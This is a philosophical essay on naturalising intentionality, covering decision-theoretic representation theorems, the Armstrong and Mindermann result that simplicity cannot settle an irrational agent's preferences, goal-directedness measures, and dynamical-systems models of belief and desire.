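Some philosophers think that every theory of this kind starts in the wrong place and should start with consciousness, in the sense of what an experience is like for the person who has it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality ground aboutness in consciousness in this sense. *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) is a dialogue whose main characters disagree about much else but are both attracted to the idea that original intentionality is the same thing as consciousness, though neither character speaks for Bourget and Mendelovici.

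One of their reasons is that we can think about things that do not exist. The thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly, but a simple causal link cannot account for the difference, because neither has ever caused a thought. One of the characters also doubts that any ordinary relation could make an outside object present to the mind. Neither living on the same planet as a singer nor being affected by him makes him present to your mind.

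If what an experience is like settles its content, the disjunction problem does not arise in its usual form. Ana's experience at dusk was mistaken because it presented a dog and the animal was a fox, whatever usually causes such experiences. But perhaps her experience presented only a shape and colour that many dogs have, and that the fox had too. Then nothing was false until she judged that the animal was a dog, and we would need to know whether that judgement has an experience of its own that distinguishes dogs from things that look like them.

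Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, calls this approach a nonstarter as a general theory, because much intentionality is unconscious. Even when Ana is asleep, she still believes that the shop opens at eight. He prefers to explain unconscious representation first, by the functional roles of internal states and how they track the environment, and to bring in consciousness where needed. He adds that brains can recombine their representations and keep track of how far the result departs from their general picture of the world, which would explain how someone can think of Pegasus deliberately and without error.

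Angela Mendelovici answered him in the discussion below Piccinini's article. She agrees that theories like his may be the best way to understand the representations that neuroscientists study. But she thinks that conscious thoughts have an entirely different feature, which we notice when we have them, and that anyone who says the two are the same needs an argument. Pointing out that both allow misrepresentation is not enough, because she thinks states without intentionality can misrepresent too. She holds that unconscious beliefs have something like derived intentionality, while lower-level brain processes have only the scientific kind of representation.

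Piccinini concedes that a full explanation of conscious thought will have to include consciousness, but he seems to have the better case on error. A state can be false if something fixes a condition for it and that condition fails to hold. Unconscious states appear to meet this description, even if conscious ones have something more. If Mendelovici is right about the something more, a purely causal description of Ana at dusk would be incomplete because it left out her experience, not because it left out an "ought".

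## Can beliefs and goals be read off behaviour without assuming rationality?

Suppose Ana takes an umbrella whenever the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by how bad it would be for her to get soaked, is greater than 2, the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella. She may give rain a probability of 0.3 and rate a soaking at 10, or give rain a probability of 0.75 and rate a soaking at 4. Both products are 3, so she takes the umbrella either way. A neighbour who sees her with it can't tell whether she doubts that it will rain but would hate to get soaked, or expects rain but wouldn't mind it much.

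The neighbour has also assumed that Ana follows this rule. Without that assumption, Ana might be certain of sunshine, or might love getting wet. Some assumption has to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, and Davidson argued that it had to be rationality. The mathematics of choice shows more exactly what this assumption must do, which makes it easier to see whether a different one could replace it.

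### Recovering beliefs and desires from many choices

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to separate beliefs from desires by using many choices instead of one. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he first looks for a proposition that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake. He uses it to measure how strongly she prefers some things to others, and derives her degrees of belief last. For Ana, the method might go like this:

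1. Offer her a cake if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the reverse. If she likes cake but doesn't mind which bet she gets, she gives heads a probability of 0.5.
2. Ask her to choose between carrying the umbrella, at a cost of 2, and a coin toss that leaves her soaked on heads and dry without an umbrella on tails. If a soaking costs her 4, the toss costs 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, so she won't mind which she gets. If a soaking costs her 10, the toss costs 5, and she will prefer the umbrella.
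3. Make the umbrella heavier until she doesn't mind whether she carries it or risks the weather. In both versions of the story this happens when carrying it costs 3, which further coin tosses can establish. If a soaking costs her 4, she gives rain a probability of 3/4. If it costs her 10, she gives it 3/10.

Each step assumes that Ana's attitudes fit together in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that his definition of an even chance presupposes that her probabilities for a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If she gave heads 0.3 and tails 0.3, she would be just as indifferent between the two cake bets, and we would wrongly record 0.5. The other steps assume that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Ramsey also needs Ana not to care about heads as such, but this assumption may be unnecessary, since Elliott's *Ramsey without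 Ethical Neutrality* develops a similar theorem without it.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes how his axioms about preferences yield probabilities and utilities together. One idea behind the theorem is that if Ana would rather have a prize depend on rain than on the shop being shut, she considers rain more likely.

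The reference article *Decision Theory* divides this approach into three steps. The theorist lays down axioms about preferences, argues that they are requirements of rationality, and proves that anyone who satisfies them prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, given some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The proof doesn't use the second step. It also works if the axioms merely describe how some creature happens to choose, so Savage's theorem assumes that preferences are coherent, not that they ought to be. Ramsey also wanted what he called "a purely psychological method of measuring belief". In *Truth and Probability* (Ramsey 1926), he admits that nobody can measure belief without some "hypothesis or fiction", but says physicists need the same for their measurements.

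Coherence is a harder assumption to drop. A reader's comment on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* describes an urn with 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than green, but the second requires the opposite, because blue adds the same probability to both bets.

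These preferences violate one of Savage's axioms, so his method can't recover the person's beliefs. But she plainly has some, including the belief that a third of the balls are red. Recovering them still takes a rule for how she values bets, but a different rule from Savage's can do it. Suppose she values each bet by adding three quarters of its worst possible chance of winning to one quarter of its best. Green might have any chance from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on green gets 1/6, and a bet on red gets 1/3. "Red or blue" gets 1/2, and "green or blue" gets 2/3. This rule reproduces her preferences and explains them by her dislike of unknown odds.

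Even when someone satisfies all the axioms, the numbers may not describe what is in her head. Suppose Ana's conviction that it will rain has a strength of only 0.09, but she multiplies harms by the square root of that strength, which is 0.3. She will choose exactly like someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 and follows the usual rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that other rules may fit the same preferences, but suggest that the usual rule is the best explanation of them. That seems reasonable here because the square root is an unnecessary complication, though simplicity may not always settle the matter.

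### Three explanations of a man who picks tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can recover from behaviour if we don't know the rule that links it to a person's values. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the use of a computer program to infer what people value from what they do. They represent a person by a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases.

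Suppose a man called Tom always picks tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit this:

| Tom's planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick what you value most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Pick what you value least | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Pick tea, whatever you value | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A host who wants to please Tom should bring him tea in the first case and coffee in the second. In the third, it doesn't matter what she brings.

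Watching Tom for longer can't tell us what he values unless we assume something about his planner. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that we already know what Tom would do in every situation, and combinations of all three kinds still fit. For example, we can't show that Tom is more than a creature of habit by putting sour milk in the tea and seeing him switch to coffee, because the third planner would include the instruction to pick coffee when the milk is sour. Their general result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

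Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, but this preference gives us little reason to reject the three odd combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We need only a short instruction to get Tom's behaviour from a planner and a reward function, so no combination that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The odd combinations are not much more complex than the behaviour, because we can build them from a program for it by adding a few short instructions, such as "ignore the rewards" or "give a reward of 1 to whatever Tom does". Suppose the shortest program for his behaviour takes 10,000 bits and each set of extra instructions takes 20. Then every combination that fits needs at least 9,980 bits, and the creature of habit needs at most 10,020.

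The same goes for reversing both Tom's values and how he acts on them. We can change any sensible account of his tastes and mistakes so that he values the opposite of everything and pursues the opposite of what he values. The new account fits the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is *more* complex than the odd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible account has to specify the strength of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. This reason isn't convincing, because any program that reproduces people's behaviour has to reproduce these effects too. If human brains combine something like values with something like planning, the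 shortest program for Tom's behaviour may do the same, and the odd combinations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

We can also invent odd rivals to any theory in physics. We could replace laws that produce the history of the world from starting conditions with a "law" that lists the whole history, leaving the starting conditions to do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

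But Armstrong and Mindermann can show without the conjecture that simplicity is an unreliable guide to what Tom values. Even if the sensible account is the simplest, it may be only a few instructions shorter than the others, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a basic command for "pick what you value least", the reversed account of Tom might be shorter. This matters to somebody who wants to know what Tom would like, but not to somebody who only wants to predict what he will drink, since all the accounts make the same predictions.

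The second row of the table can be answered differently. If a state always leads Tom away from coffee, and he is never disappointed when there isn't any, it looks more like disliking coffee than valuing it. This reply assumes that desires tend to bring about what they are desires for. The assumption resembles Cherniak's condition on action and is much weaker than the rationality requirement, since it doesn't require Tom's beliefs to be consistent or well supported. It is also not a norm, because it only specifies which states count as desires. It excludes the man who picks what he values least but not the creature of habit, so it isn't enough on its own.

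### What could replace full rationality?

Many researchers assume that people make random errors. In the most common model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times his reliability, a number for how consistently he picks the better option. Suppose Tom now picks tea 80% of the time, or four times as often as coffee. The difference in value between the drinks, multiplied by his reliability, must then be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. He may have a strong preference and be careless, or a weak one and be careful. To tell which, we need to assume that he is equally reliable in other choices, or measure his reliability in some other way.

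According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this model fits some data on human behaviour better than perfect rationality does, but it goes wrong when people repeatedly make the same mistake. A woman might set her alarm for six every night and switch it off every morning. If we assume her errors are random, we would infer from her mornings that she wants to stay in bed, but we couldn't explain why she sets the alarm. If we assume instead that she gives too much weight to whatever is immediate, we can explain both and predict that she might put the clock across the room.

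These models are empirical hypotheses that psychologists can test against other models. They use the best choice as a reference point without implying that anyone ought to make it. A norm could enter when we say which part of the pattern is the mistake. Perhaps the woman wants one thing at night and another in the morning, and neither desire reflects a bias. If both descriptions predict the same behaviour, someone who insists that she *really* wants to get up may be expressing a view about how she should live, but we don't need that view to predict what she will do with the clock.

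Some theorists try to defend the assumption of rationality by treating biases as the best use of limited time and computing power, perhaps in the environments where our ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution favours, which is leaving more descendants.

Evidence about what happens inside a person could also replace some of the assumption of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice has to choose between folding and calling, which means matching his bet so that they compare hands, and she calls. There are two explanations:

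- She wants the money, and she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand.
- She is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win. She has concluded from his confidence that he probably has the stronger hand.

In this situation the two goals are exact opposites, yet Alice would call with either one. If she were a computer program, we could tell which goal she had from her code, though not from her move. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

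This is ordinary causal evidence and involves no norm. But the code helps only if we know what its variables stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain has no named variables. So an inspector needs a theory of what internal states represent, such as Millikan's or Neander's. If one of those theories succeeds without presupposing rationality, evidence about mechanism can be neutral too.

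There are also practical obstacles to finding goals inside a system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two simple tasks. They then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. Neither linear probes nor more flexible non-linear ones did better than chance. They conclude that systems can have the same goal in so many different forms that we can't expect to find it by looking inside. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it covered only small, simple networks and, as they acknowledge, the probes may be at fault, although both kinds failed. Internal states are sometimes easier to interpret, as with the cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in certain places.

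People also understand one another by relying on what humans have in common. Most of us are hungry by evening, dislike getting soaked and forget things when we are tired. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too. Since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They also compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

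The comparison is misleading because whether Tom values tea is a question of fact, even if nobody can deduce the answer from his behaviour. Likewise, a diagnosis isn't normative just because we can't deduce the cause of a fever from the patient's temperature. The separate question of what a helpful machine ought to do for Tom does involve a norm. The assumption that people generally dislike being soaked is a claim about human beings that could be false. Natural selection may have built such assumptions into us, in which case we can rely on them without having learned them from observation. Interpreters who follow Grandy's principle of humanity use this sort of knowledge.

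Armstrong and Mindermann make a stronger case about the assumption of what counts as roughly rational. They cite a study in which people disagreed about which of two choices between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Americans and Indians also give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If observers rely on their own views of how people should reason to separate a man's values from his mistakes, those views affect the result. To describe him neutrally, we must then either find some fact about him that settles which are values and which are mistakes, or report his behaviour and inner processes without separating the two.

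### Measuring how goal-directed a mouse is

An observer can also ask a more modest question: whether a particular goal helps to predict what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals when they are useful for prediction. It compares the best predictions we can make by assuming that a system pursues a certain goal with those we could make by assuming that it acts at random.

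In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. We calculate its score as follows:

1. Assume that the mouse values getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at −1, and choose the level of reliability that best predicts its behaviour. This gives a model that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
2. Find the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to what the mouse actually does. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
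3. Do the same for a model that tosses a coin. This gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. Subtract the second result from the first: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. We can also treat the score as evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, this record is about 47 times more probable on a model that gives it an 80% chance of going to the cheese each time than on a model where it moves at random.

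The measure doesn't require the mouse to be fully rational. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so they assume as little as possible about how the mouse chooses. The score fell steadily when they added randomness to the moves of a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because a larger target is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

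But Tom's problem reappears. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since the measure counts avoiding a goal as just as directed as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could get a negative score instead. A mouse that wants the cheese but always takes the smell to be coming from the left would be harder to deal with. It always turns left and gets the cheese half the time, so its score for the cheese is 0. Ascribing a desire for cheese and a false belief would let us predict its behaviour perfectly, but so would ascribing a habit of turning left. The measure therefore allows for random error but not for consistent mistakes like this, and it can't replace evidence about what is going on inside the mouse.

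### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

The score also depends on which goals we consider. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if we count a thing's own movements as a goal, anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score. And if the mouse were pursuing something we hadn't thought of, its score might be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal.

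Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that different observers may choose different models. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese where there isn't any. No route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish searching from wandering. Another is a mouse so close to a black hole that it will end up there whichever way it turns. These cases show that behaviour can fail to reveal a goal, but they don't rule out there being a fact about whether the mouse is searching. We could test whether the first mouse is searching by putting some cheese down and seeing what it does.

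A more serious problem arises when two mice can see each other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on how the other makes its decisions, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly infer that simple models may fail in realistic settings. It doesn't follow that the mice have no goals of their own, any more than the difficulty of predicting three planets' orbits shows that the planets have no definite positions.

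Critics' best argument against reading goals off behaviour alone is about how specific a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. All four goals may fit what it has done so far, so an observer has to choose one before measuring anything.

This makes the score relative to a choice, but not subjective. Two observers who ask about the same mouse, cheese and set of movements will both get 0.19. Ramsey made a similar point about degrees of belief, which he compared to the interval of time between two events. Since Einstein, physicists have accepted that this interval has no exact value until we specify how to measure it, but they haven't concluded that time is subjective.

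Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that physicists know how measurements made in different ways are related, whereas we have no rule for converting a score for wanting cheese into one for wanting something yellow. They could add that for Dennett, whose idea the measure puts into practice, having a goal is just being usefully described as having it, so several descriptions may be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who accepts Dennett's view and also thinks the measure uncovers a hidden goal inside the mouse. But someone who thinks goals cause behaviour can treat the score as evidence about those causes.

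Experiments can then narrow down what the mouse's goal is. We can replace the cheese with yellow wax, feed the mouse beforehand, or swap one piece of cheese for another. If it ignores the wax and eats any cheese we offer, but only when it is hungry, we have learned something about the mouse and not just about our model. Some descriptions may still be impossible to tell apart by experiment, as with the frog and its specks. In that case the mouse's goal may be less specific than our words for it.

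## What does a neutral description of intentional dynamics consist of?

Suppose experiments have shown that a mouse wants cheese when it is hungry. We still don't know how wanting cheese gets the mouse across the room, why it keeps going when the smell fades, or what makes it stop. A theory of intentional dynamics has to answer questions like these. For Ana's walk to the closed shop, it would have to supply four things:

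1. States directed at things, such as her desire for milk and her belief that the shop is open.
2. Laws that describe how these states start, how long they last, how they affect one another and how they end.
3. A link from these states to her behaviour.
4. A notion of success and failure, on which her belief was false and she failed to get milk.

The description is neutral if it does all this in causal, statistical or functional terms, without calling any of it reasonable. It would apply just as well to someone who believed the shop was open because she had dreamt it. The rules of inference in Grüne-Yanoff's intelligibility requirement supply part of the second item, but they specify only which attitude leads to which and don't explain why Ana still wants milk after she has stopped to talk to a neighbour.

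### A state that outlasts its cause

Dynamic field theory describes how the activity of groups of nerve cells changes from moment to moment. Its simplest component is a node, which stands for one such group. We can treat D, the state Ana is in whenever she takes something for a dog, as a node that obeys this equation:

τ du/dt = −u + h + s + c·g(u)

Here u is the node's activity, and D is present when u is above zero. The signal from Ana's eyes is s, and τ determines how slowly u changes. Without a signal, an inactive node rests at h, which we can set to −2. In the last term, c is 3 and g(u) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so an active node excites itself.

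The activity stops changing when du/dt is zero. This happens when the activity is s − 2 if the node is off, or s − 2 + 3 = s + 1 if it is on. The node can stay off only if s − 2 is at most zero, so s must be at most 2. It can stay on only if s + 1 is above zero, so s must be greater than −1. Between −1 and 2, both states are stable, and the node's history determines which one it is in.

Now suppose a dog runs past:

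1. Before the dog appears, s is 0 and u is −2.
2. The dog comes into view and s rises to 2.5. The activity climbs past zero, the node starts to excite itself, and u settles at 3.5.
3. The dog runs behind a wall and s returns to 0. The activity falls to 1 but stays above zero, so D persists although the dog is out of sight.
4. Ana looks behind the wall and finds nothing there. If this sends the node an inhibiting signal of −1.5, u falls below zero and D ends. When the inhibition stops too, u returns to −2.

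In the second step, u takes about 1.6 × τ to reach zero. So if τ is 100 milliseconds, a glimpse shorter than about 160 milliseconds has no lasting effect. The persistence in the third step depends on c. If c were 1.5, the node would need a signal above 0.5 to stay on, and D would end soon after the dog disappeared. Researchers could test these predictions without asking whether Ana *ought* to go on thinking about the dog.

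The equation doesn't determine what D is about, since a fox at dusk that produced a signal of 2.5 would have the same effect. It also doesn't determine whether Ana is making a mistake in the third step. If D makes her reach out to pat a dog, she seems to be wrong about what is in front of her, but if it makes her say that a dog has just gone by, she is right. Nor is persistence enough to make D about something, since a light switch also stays where somebody put it and isn't about anything. The model illustrates the second item on the list, and the other three have to come from the node's connections to Ana's eyes, her limbs and other nodes.

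### A robot that paints cubes

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, connected many such components to control a simulated robotic vehicle with a camera and an arm. Besides nodes, they used fields, which are continuous rows of points, one for each value of a feature such as hue. A field follows the same kind of equation as the node, but each point excites its neighbours and inhibits points farther away, and the threshold is gradual. Activity therefore gathers in a peak, whose position represents a particular hue or place.

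They organised these components using the philosopher John Searle's classification. Perception, memory and belief have a mind-to-world direction of fit, like the detective's list in Anscombe's story. Desires, plans and the intentions that drive an ongoing movement have a world-to-mind direction of fit, like the shopper's list.

The robot's world contains tall buckets of paint and small cubes that it can paint. Fixed but arbitrary rules determine the colour that results from putting a given paint on a cube of a given colour. The robot learns these rules by painting cubes and registering the results. Each belief is a node that connects three colours: those of the paint, the cube before painting and the cube afterwards. The robot's desire is a peak at the colour it is to produce.

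In the simulations, the robot fulfilled its desire roughly as follows:

1. The desired colour activated a belief about how to produce it, and this belief supplied the colour of paint to look for, which was yellow.
2. The robot recalled where the yellow bucket was. It had stored the positions of a purple bucket, a purple cube, a yellow cube and a yellow bucket. The cue "yellow" supported two of these and the cue "tall" supported two, but only the yellow bucket got enough support from both for a peak to form at its position.
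3. The robot drove there and collected paint.
4. It tried to recall a cube of the colour it needed, but it had not stored one. About 22 seconds into the run, the recall failed and the robot began to search.
5. The first object of the right colour turned out to be a bucket, so the robot searched again until it found a cube, and painted it.

The robot therefore has states that depend on objects, laws governing how those states change, and behaviour that depends on both. No component checks whether a step is reasonable. A belief becomes active because it receives more input than other beliefs, and the robot would have acted the same way on a false rule if it had learned one. Only one belief can be active at a time, so the robot could presumably store two contradictory rules and act on whichever the situation activated. A person who has one belief about the shop when she shops and another when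 she gossips may be similar.

Tekülve and Schöner acknowledge that the robot's goals are "entirely trivial and static". The simulations show how a desire could control behaviour once it exists, but not how desires arise, compete or change.

### How a desire ends

Searle calls the state of affairs that would fulfil a desire its condition of satisfaction. Tekülve and Schöner make this logical idea part of a robot's mechanism. Each of the robot's intentions is paired with a component that compares the predicted result with what the robot perceives. When the two match, the component becomes active and usually switches the intention off.

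The one-node model needs only a second node to do this. Suppose a node like the first is on at u = 1 while Ana is out to get milk. A detector node rests at −2 and doesn't excite itself. It receives 1.5 from the first node while that node is on, and another 1.5 while Ana sees milk in her hand. Either input alone brings the detector only to −0.5, but both together bring it to 1. The active detector sends −2 to the first node, which can't stay on with a signal below −1. Once that node is off, the detector loses half its input and switches off too.

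So the intention comes first and lasts as long as the action, the detector comes on briefly, and then both go off. In perception, the object comes first and causes the peak to form, and there is no separate detector. The usual explanation of direction of fit, described in the first section, needed a detective who "should correct his list". Tekülve and Schöner get the same kind of distinction from the order of events. They also use it to classify states that involve no movement. Trying to remember where the bucket is has the world-to-mind direction, because the attempt comes first and brings about the recalled position, which a separate detector then registers.

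A second detector handles failure, or the "condition of dissatisfaction". It switches an intention off when the robot perceives a mismatch, or by default when no success has been detected within a certain time. This is how the robot gave up trying to recall a cube.

But having a goal must involve more than the order of events. A candle burns for a variable time until it has used up its wax, then goes out, yet nobody thinks it aims to get rid of the wax. One difference is that the robot can reach the same result in more than one way. When it couldn't recall a cube, it searched for one, whereas a candle under a glass just goes out.

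*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) generalises this point by interpreting a goal as an attractor, a state or course of change to which a system returns after a disturbance. The system must also be far from equilibrium, which means roughly that a flow of energy keeps it going. This tendency to return would explain why goal-directed systems persist and why they reach the same end from different starting points. A system can compensate only for a limited range of disturbances, called the attractor's basin. A candle flame that recovers its shape after a draught seems to qualify to a small extent, so on this account goal-directedness is probably a matter of degree.

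We should distinguish stable activity from stable outcomes. The activity of Ana's milk node is stable when the node stays on despite small disturbances, while the outcome is stable when she gets milk despite a closed road. Stable activity may help to explain a stable outcome, but a node could stay on for years in someone who never got any closer to having milk.

### Heated water and magnetic snakes

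Researchers who use synergetics, a theory founded by the physicist Hermann Haken, look for intentionality in much simpler systems. Their standard example is a layer of fluid heated from below. When the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, heat passes through the fluid without any visible pattern. Above a critical difference, the fluid begins to turn over in regular rolls. Researchers call the temperature difference a control parameter and the strength of the rolling pattern an order parameter.

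The psychologist Wolfgang Tschacher gives the equations in *Intentionality: Steps Towards Naturalization on the Basis of Complex Dynamical Systems* (2018). The pattern n grows at the rate dn/dt = cn, where c is the effective control parameter. As the pattern grows, it reduces the parameter that drives it, so that c = c₀ − an, where the environment sets c₀ and a is a constant. If c₀ is 2 and a is 0.5, a weak pattern grows until n reaches 4, when c is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

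Tschacher argues that the pattern is *about* the control parameter. Like a photographic film, the pattern registers its surroundings, but unlike the film, it also affects them, by reducing the temperature difference that produced it. He adds that this reduction gives the pattern a function. He does not say that the fluid has a mind, only that such systems behave "as if they were intentional". He thinks the account suits drives and goals better than beliefs, and doubts that it could easily cover the belief that a unicorn is grazing in the garden.

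Error is the harder test, even for drives. Suppose a change in the environment suddenly lowers c₀ from 2 to 1. The pattern will weaken from 4 to 2, but for a while it will be stronger than the new temperature difference can sustain. This lag is not an error unless something else makes the lagging state *about* the present conditions, and the equations don't include anything that does. If a lag were enough for misrepresentation, a pond that is still warm in the evening would misrepresent the air as warm.

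*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) applies similar ideas to an experiment with tiny nickel spheres that float on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres form chains, and the chains join into a snake that pumps water out at both ends. If one end pumps harder than the other, or a plastic bead blocks one end, the snake swims. It picks up loose spheres, grows and speeds up, and a journalist wrote that it "acts hungry".

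Beim Graben places such systems in a hierarchy of four classes, each of which contains the next:

| Class | What a member must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system | Obey physical laws | A lectern |
| Nonlinear, dissipative system away from equilibrium | Organise itself while energy flows through it | A fluid that can form rolls |
| Intentional system | Behave in a way that Dennett's intentional stance predicts | A magnetic snake |
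| True believer | Ascribe intentional states to itself and others, who can do the same in return | A person |

A lectern belongs only to the first class. Crediting it with the desire to stay where it is would not help us predict anything interesting. A self-organising system belongs to the third class because it gets rid of an imposed difference, such as a difference in temperature, in the most effective way open to it. Beim Graben says that this condition "is precisely Dennett's rationality assumption".

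So the description includes rationality by name, though the rest of it is physics. Even heated water can have this thin kind of rationality, which doesn't imply that the water ought to do anything. But it does make intentionality depend on being optimal. In a passage that beim Graben quotes from *Intentionality in non-equilibrium systems?*, Tschacher and Haken (2007) claimed that the most efficient pattern is the one that will occur. In his later article, Tschacher says it is not clear that the best pattern always occurs. In studies of four-legged animals, the gait that appeared was the one that used the least energy, but he warns that nobody has established how far such findings generalise.

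It would be odd to deny that a system has intentional states just because it settled for the second-best pattern, if it were otherwise just like the snake. The equations describe how a pattern grows whether or not a better one was available, so we could drop the assumption of optimality without changing them.

The condition for true believers is also questionable. It makes ascriptions objective by requiring that they still hold when the observer changes, which is sensible, but it also requires each believer to be an observer. A baby who can't yet ascribe beliefs to anyone would not meet the condition. Beim Graben seems to have described a community of people who interpret one another, and having beliefs may require less than that.

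### A target that shapes the throw

Ecological psychologists, who study how animals control their movements by perceiving their surroundings directly, already use the term "intentional dynamics" in a narrower sense than the one used here. It means the "perceptual control of goal-directed behavior", according to Robert Shaw's page at Trinity College, *Robert Shaw* (2016). The page lists a 1988 paper in which Shaw and Jeffrey Kinsella-Shaw proposed "a physical geometry for intentional constraints".

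The central idea is constraint. According to *Intentional Dynamics*, a page from CESPA, the University of Connecticut's centre for this research, a system fulfils an intention only if the intention serves as a "global constraint" on its local actions. In one of its examples, the location of a target constrains how someone puts a throw together.

If we ignore air resistance and the height of the thrower's hand, a ball thrown at speed v and angle θ lands v² sin(2θ)/g away, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. To hit a target 10 metres away, Ana can throw at 45 degrees and 9.9 metres per second, or at 60 degrees and 10.6 metres per second. The target determines which pairs of speed and angle will work, but not the speed or the angle by itself. If her arm is stiff and the angle comes out too high, she can still hit the target by throwing harder.

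This gives a neutral sense in which many different movements belong to one action. Researchers can also study it by changing a person's intention and measuring their movement. For example, they can ask people to steer a wheelchair through clutter either carefully or quickly.

CESPA also raises the obvious difficulty of how a future goal, perhaps years away, can constrain forces now. For a throw, the answer can be that the target is already there and the thrower can see it. That answer doesn't work for Ana, who walked to the shop because she took it to be open. The shop was closed, so its being open could not have constrained her steps. Something about Ana must have constrained them, such as a state that her earlier visits had produced.

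According to *Intentions in ecological psychology*, many ecological psychologists have avoided the notion of intention because they assume that intentions are internal states with representational content, which their approach rejects. The paper argues that they still need an account of intention. An opponent of inner representations could say that Ana's history with the street attunes her to walk that way at that hour, and that her walk then simply fails. That may be enough to account for the walk, but it is less clear how such an opponent would account for her telling a neighbour, before she sets out, that the shop is open.

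### Studying reasoning without "ought"

None of these theories explains much about how people reason. The psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans have proposed that research on reasoning should become neutral too. In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), they criticise what they call normativism, the idea that human thinking reflects a normative system by which we should measure and judge it. The philosophers' normativism about belief is a different view with the same name. Elqayam and Evans object to using a standard of good reasoning as the framework for research, and they don't discuss whether the content of a thought implies an "ought".

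One of Elqayam and Evans's objections concerns competing normative systems. They argue that evidence can help us choose between two descriptions of what people do, but not between two standards of what they should do. Suppose Ana has watched the shop on 100 mornings. The lights were on for 40 of them, and the shop was open on 20 of those and closed on the other 20. The lights were off on the remaining 60. How probable is it that *if the lights are on, the shop is open*? In classical logic, the statement is false only on the 20 mornings when the lights were on and the shop was closed, so its probability is 80%. If we instead count only the 40 mornings when the lights were on, the shop was open on 20 of them, so the probability is 50%. An experiment can show which answer people give but not which one is correct, so a psychologist who marks one of them wrong is making a choice that the data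 don't settle.

Their second objection is that researchers infer how someone reasoned from whether she got the right answer. Elqayam and Evans give the example of researchers who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower analysis and take correct answers as a sign of analysis. But people can solve some versions of the card puzzle without analysis. If the statement is changed to "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 2 on the other," the right cards are the A and the 2, because only an A paired with a 2 would make the statement false. The statement also mentions these two cards, so somebody who picks them for that reason alone, without any thought, still answers correctly.

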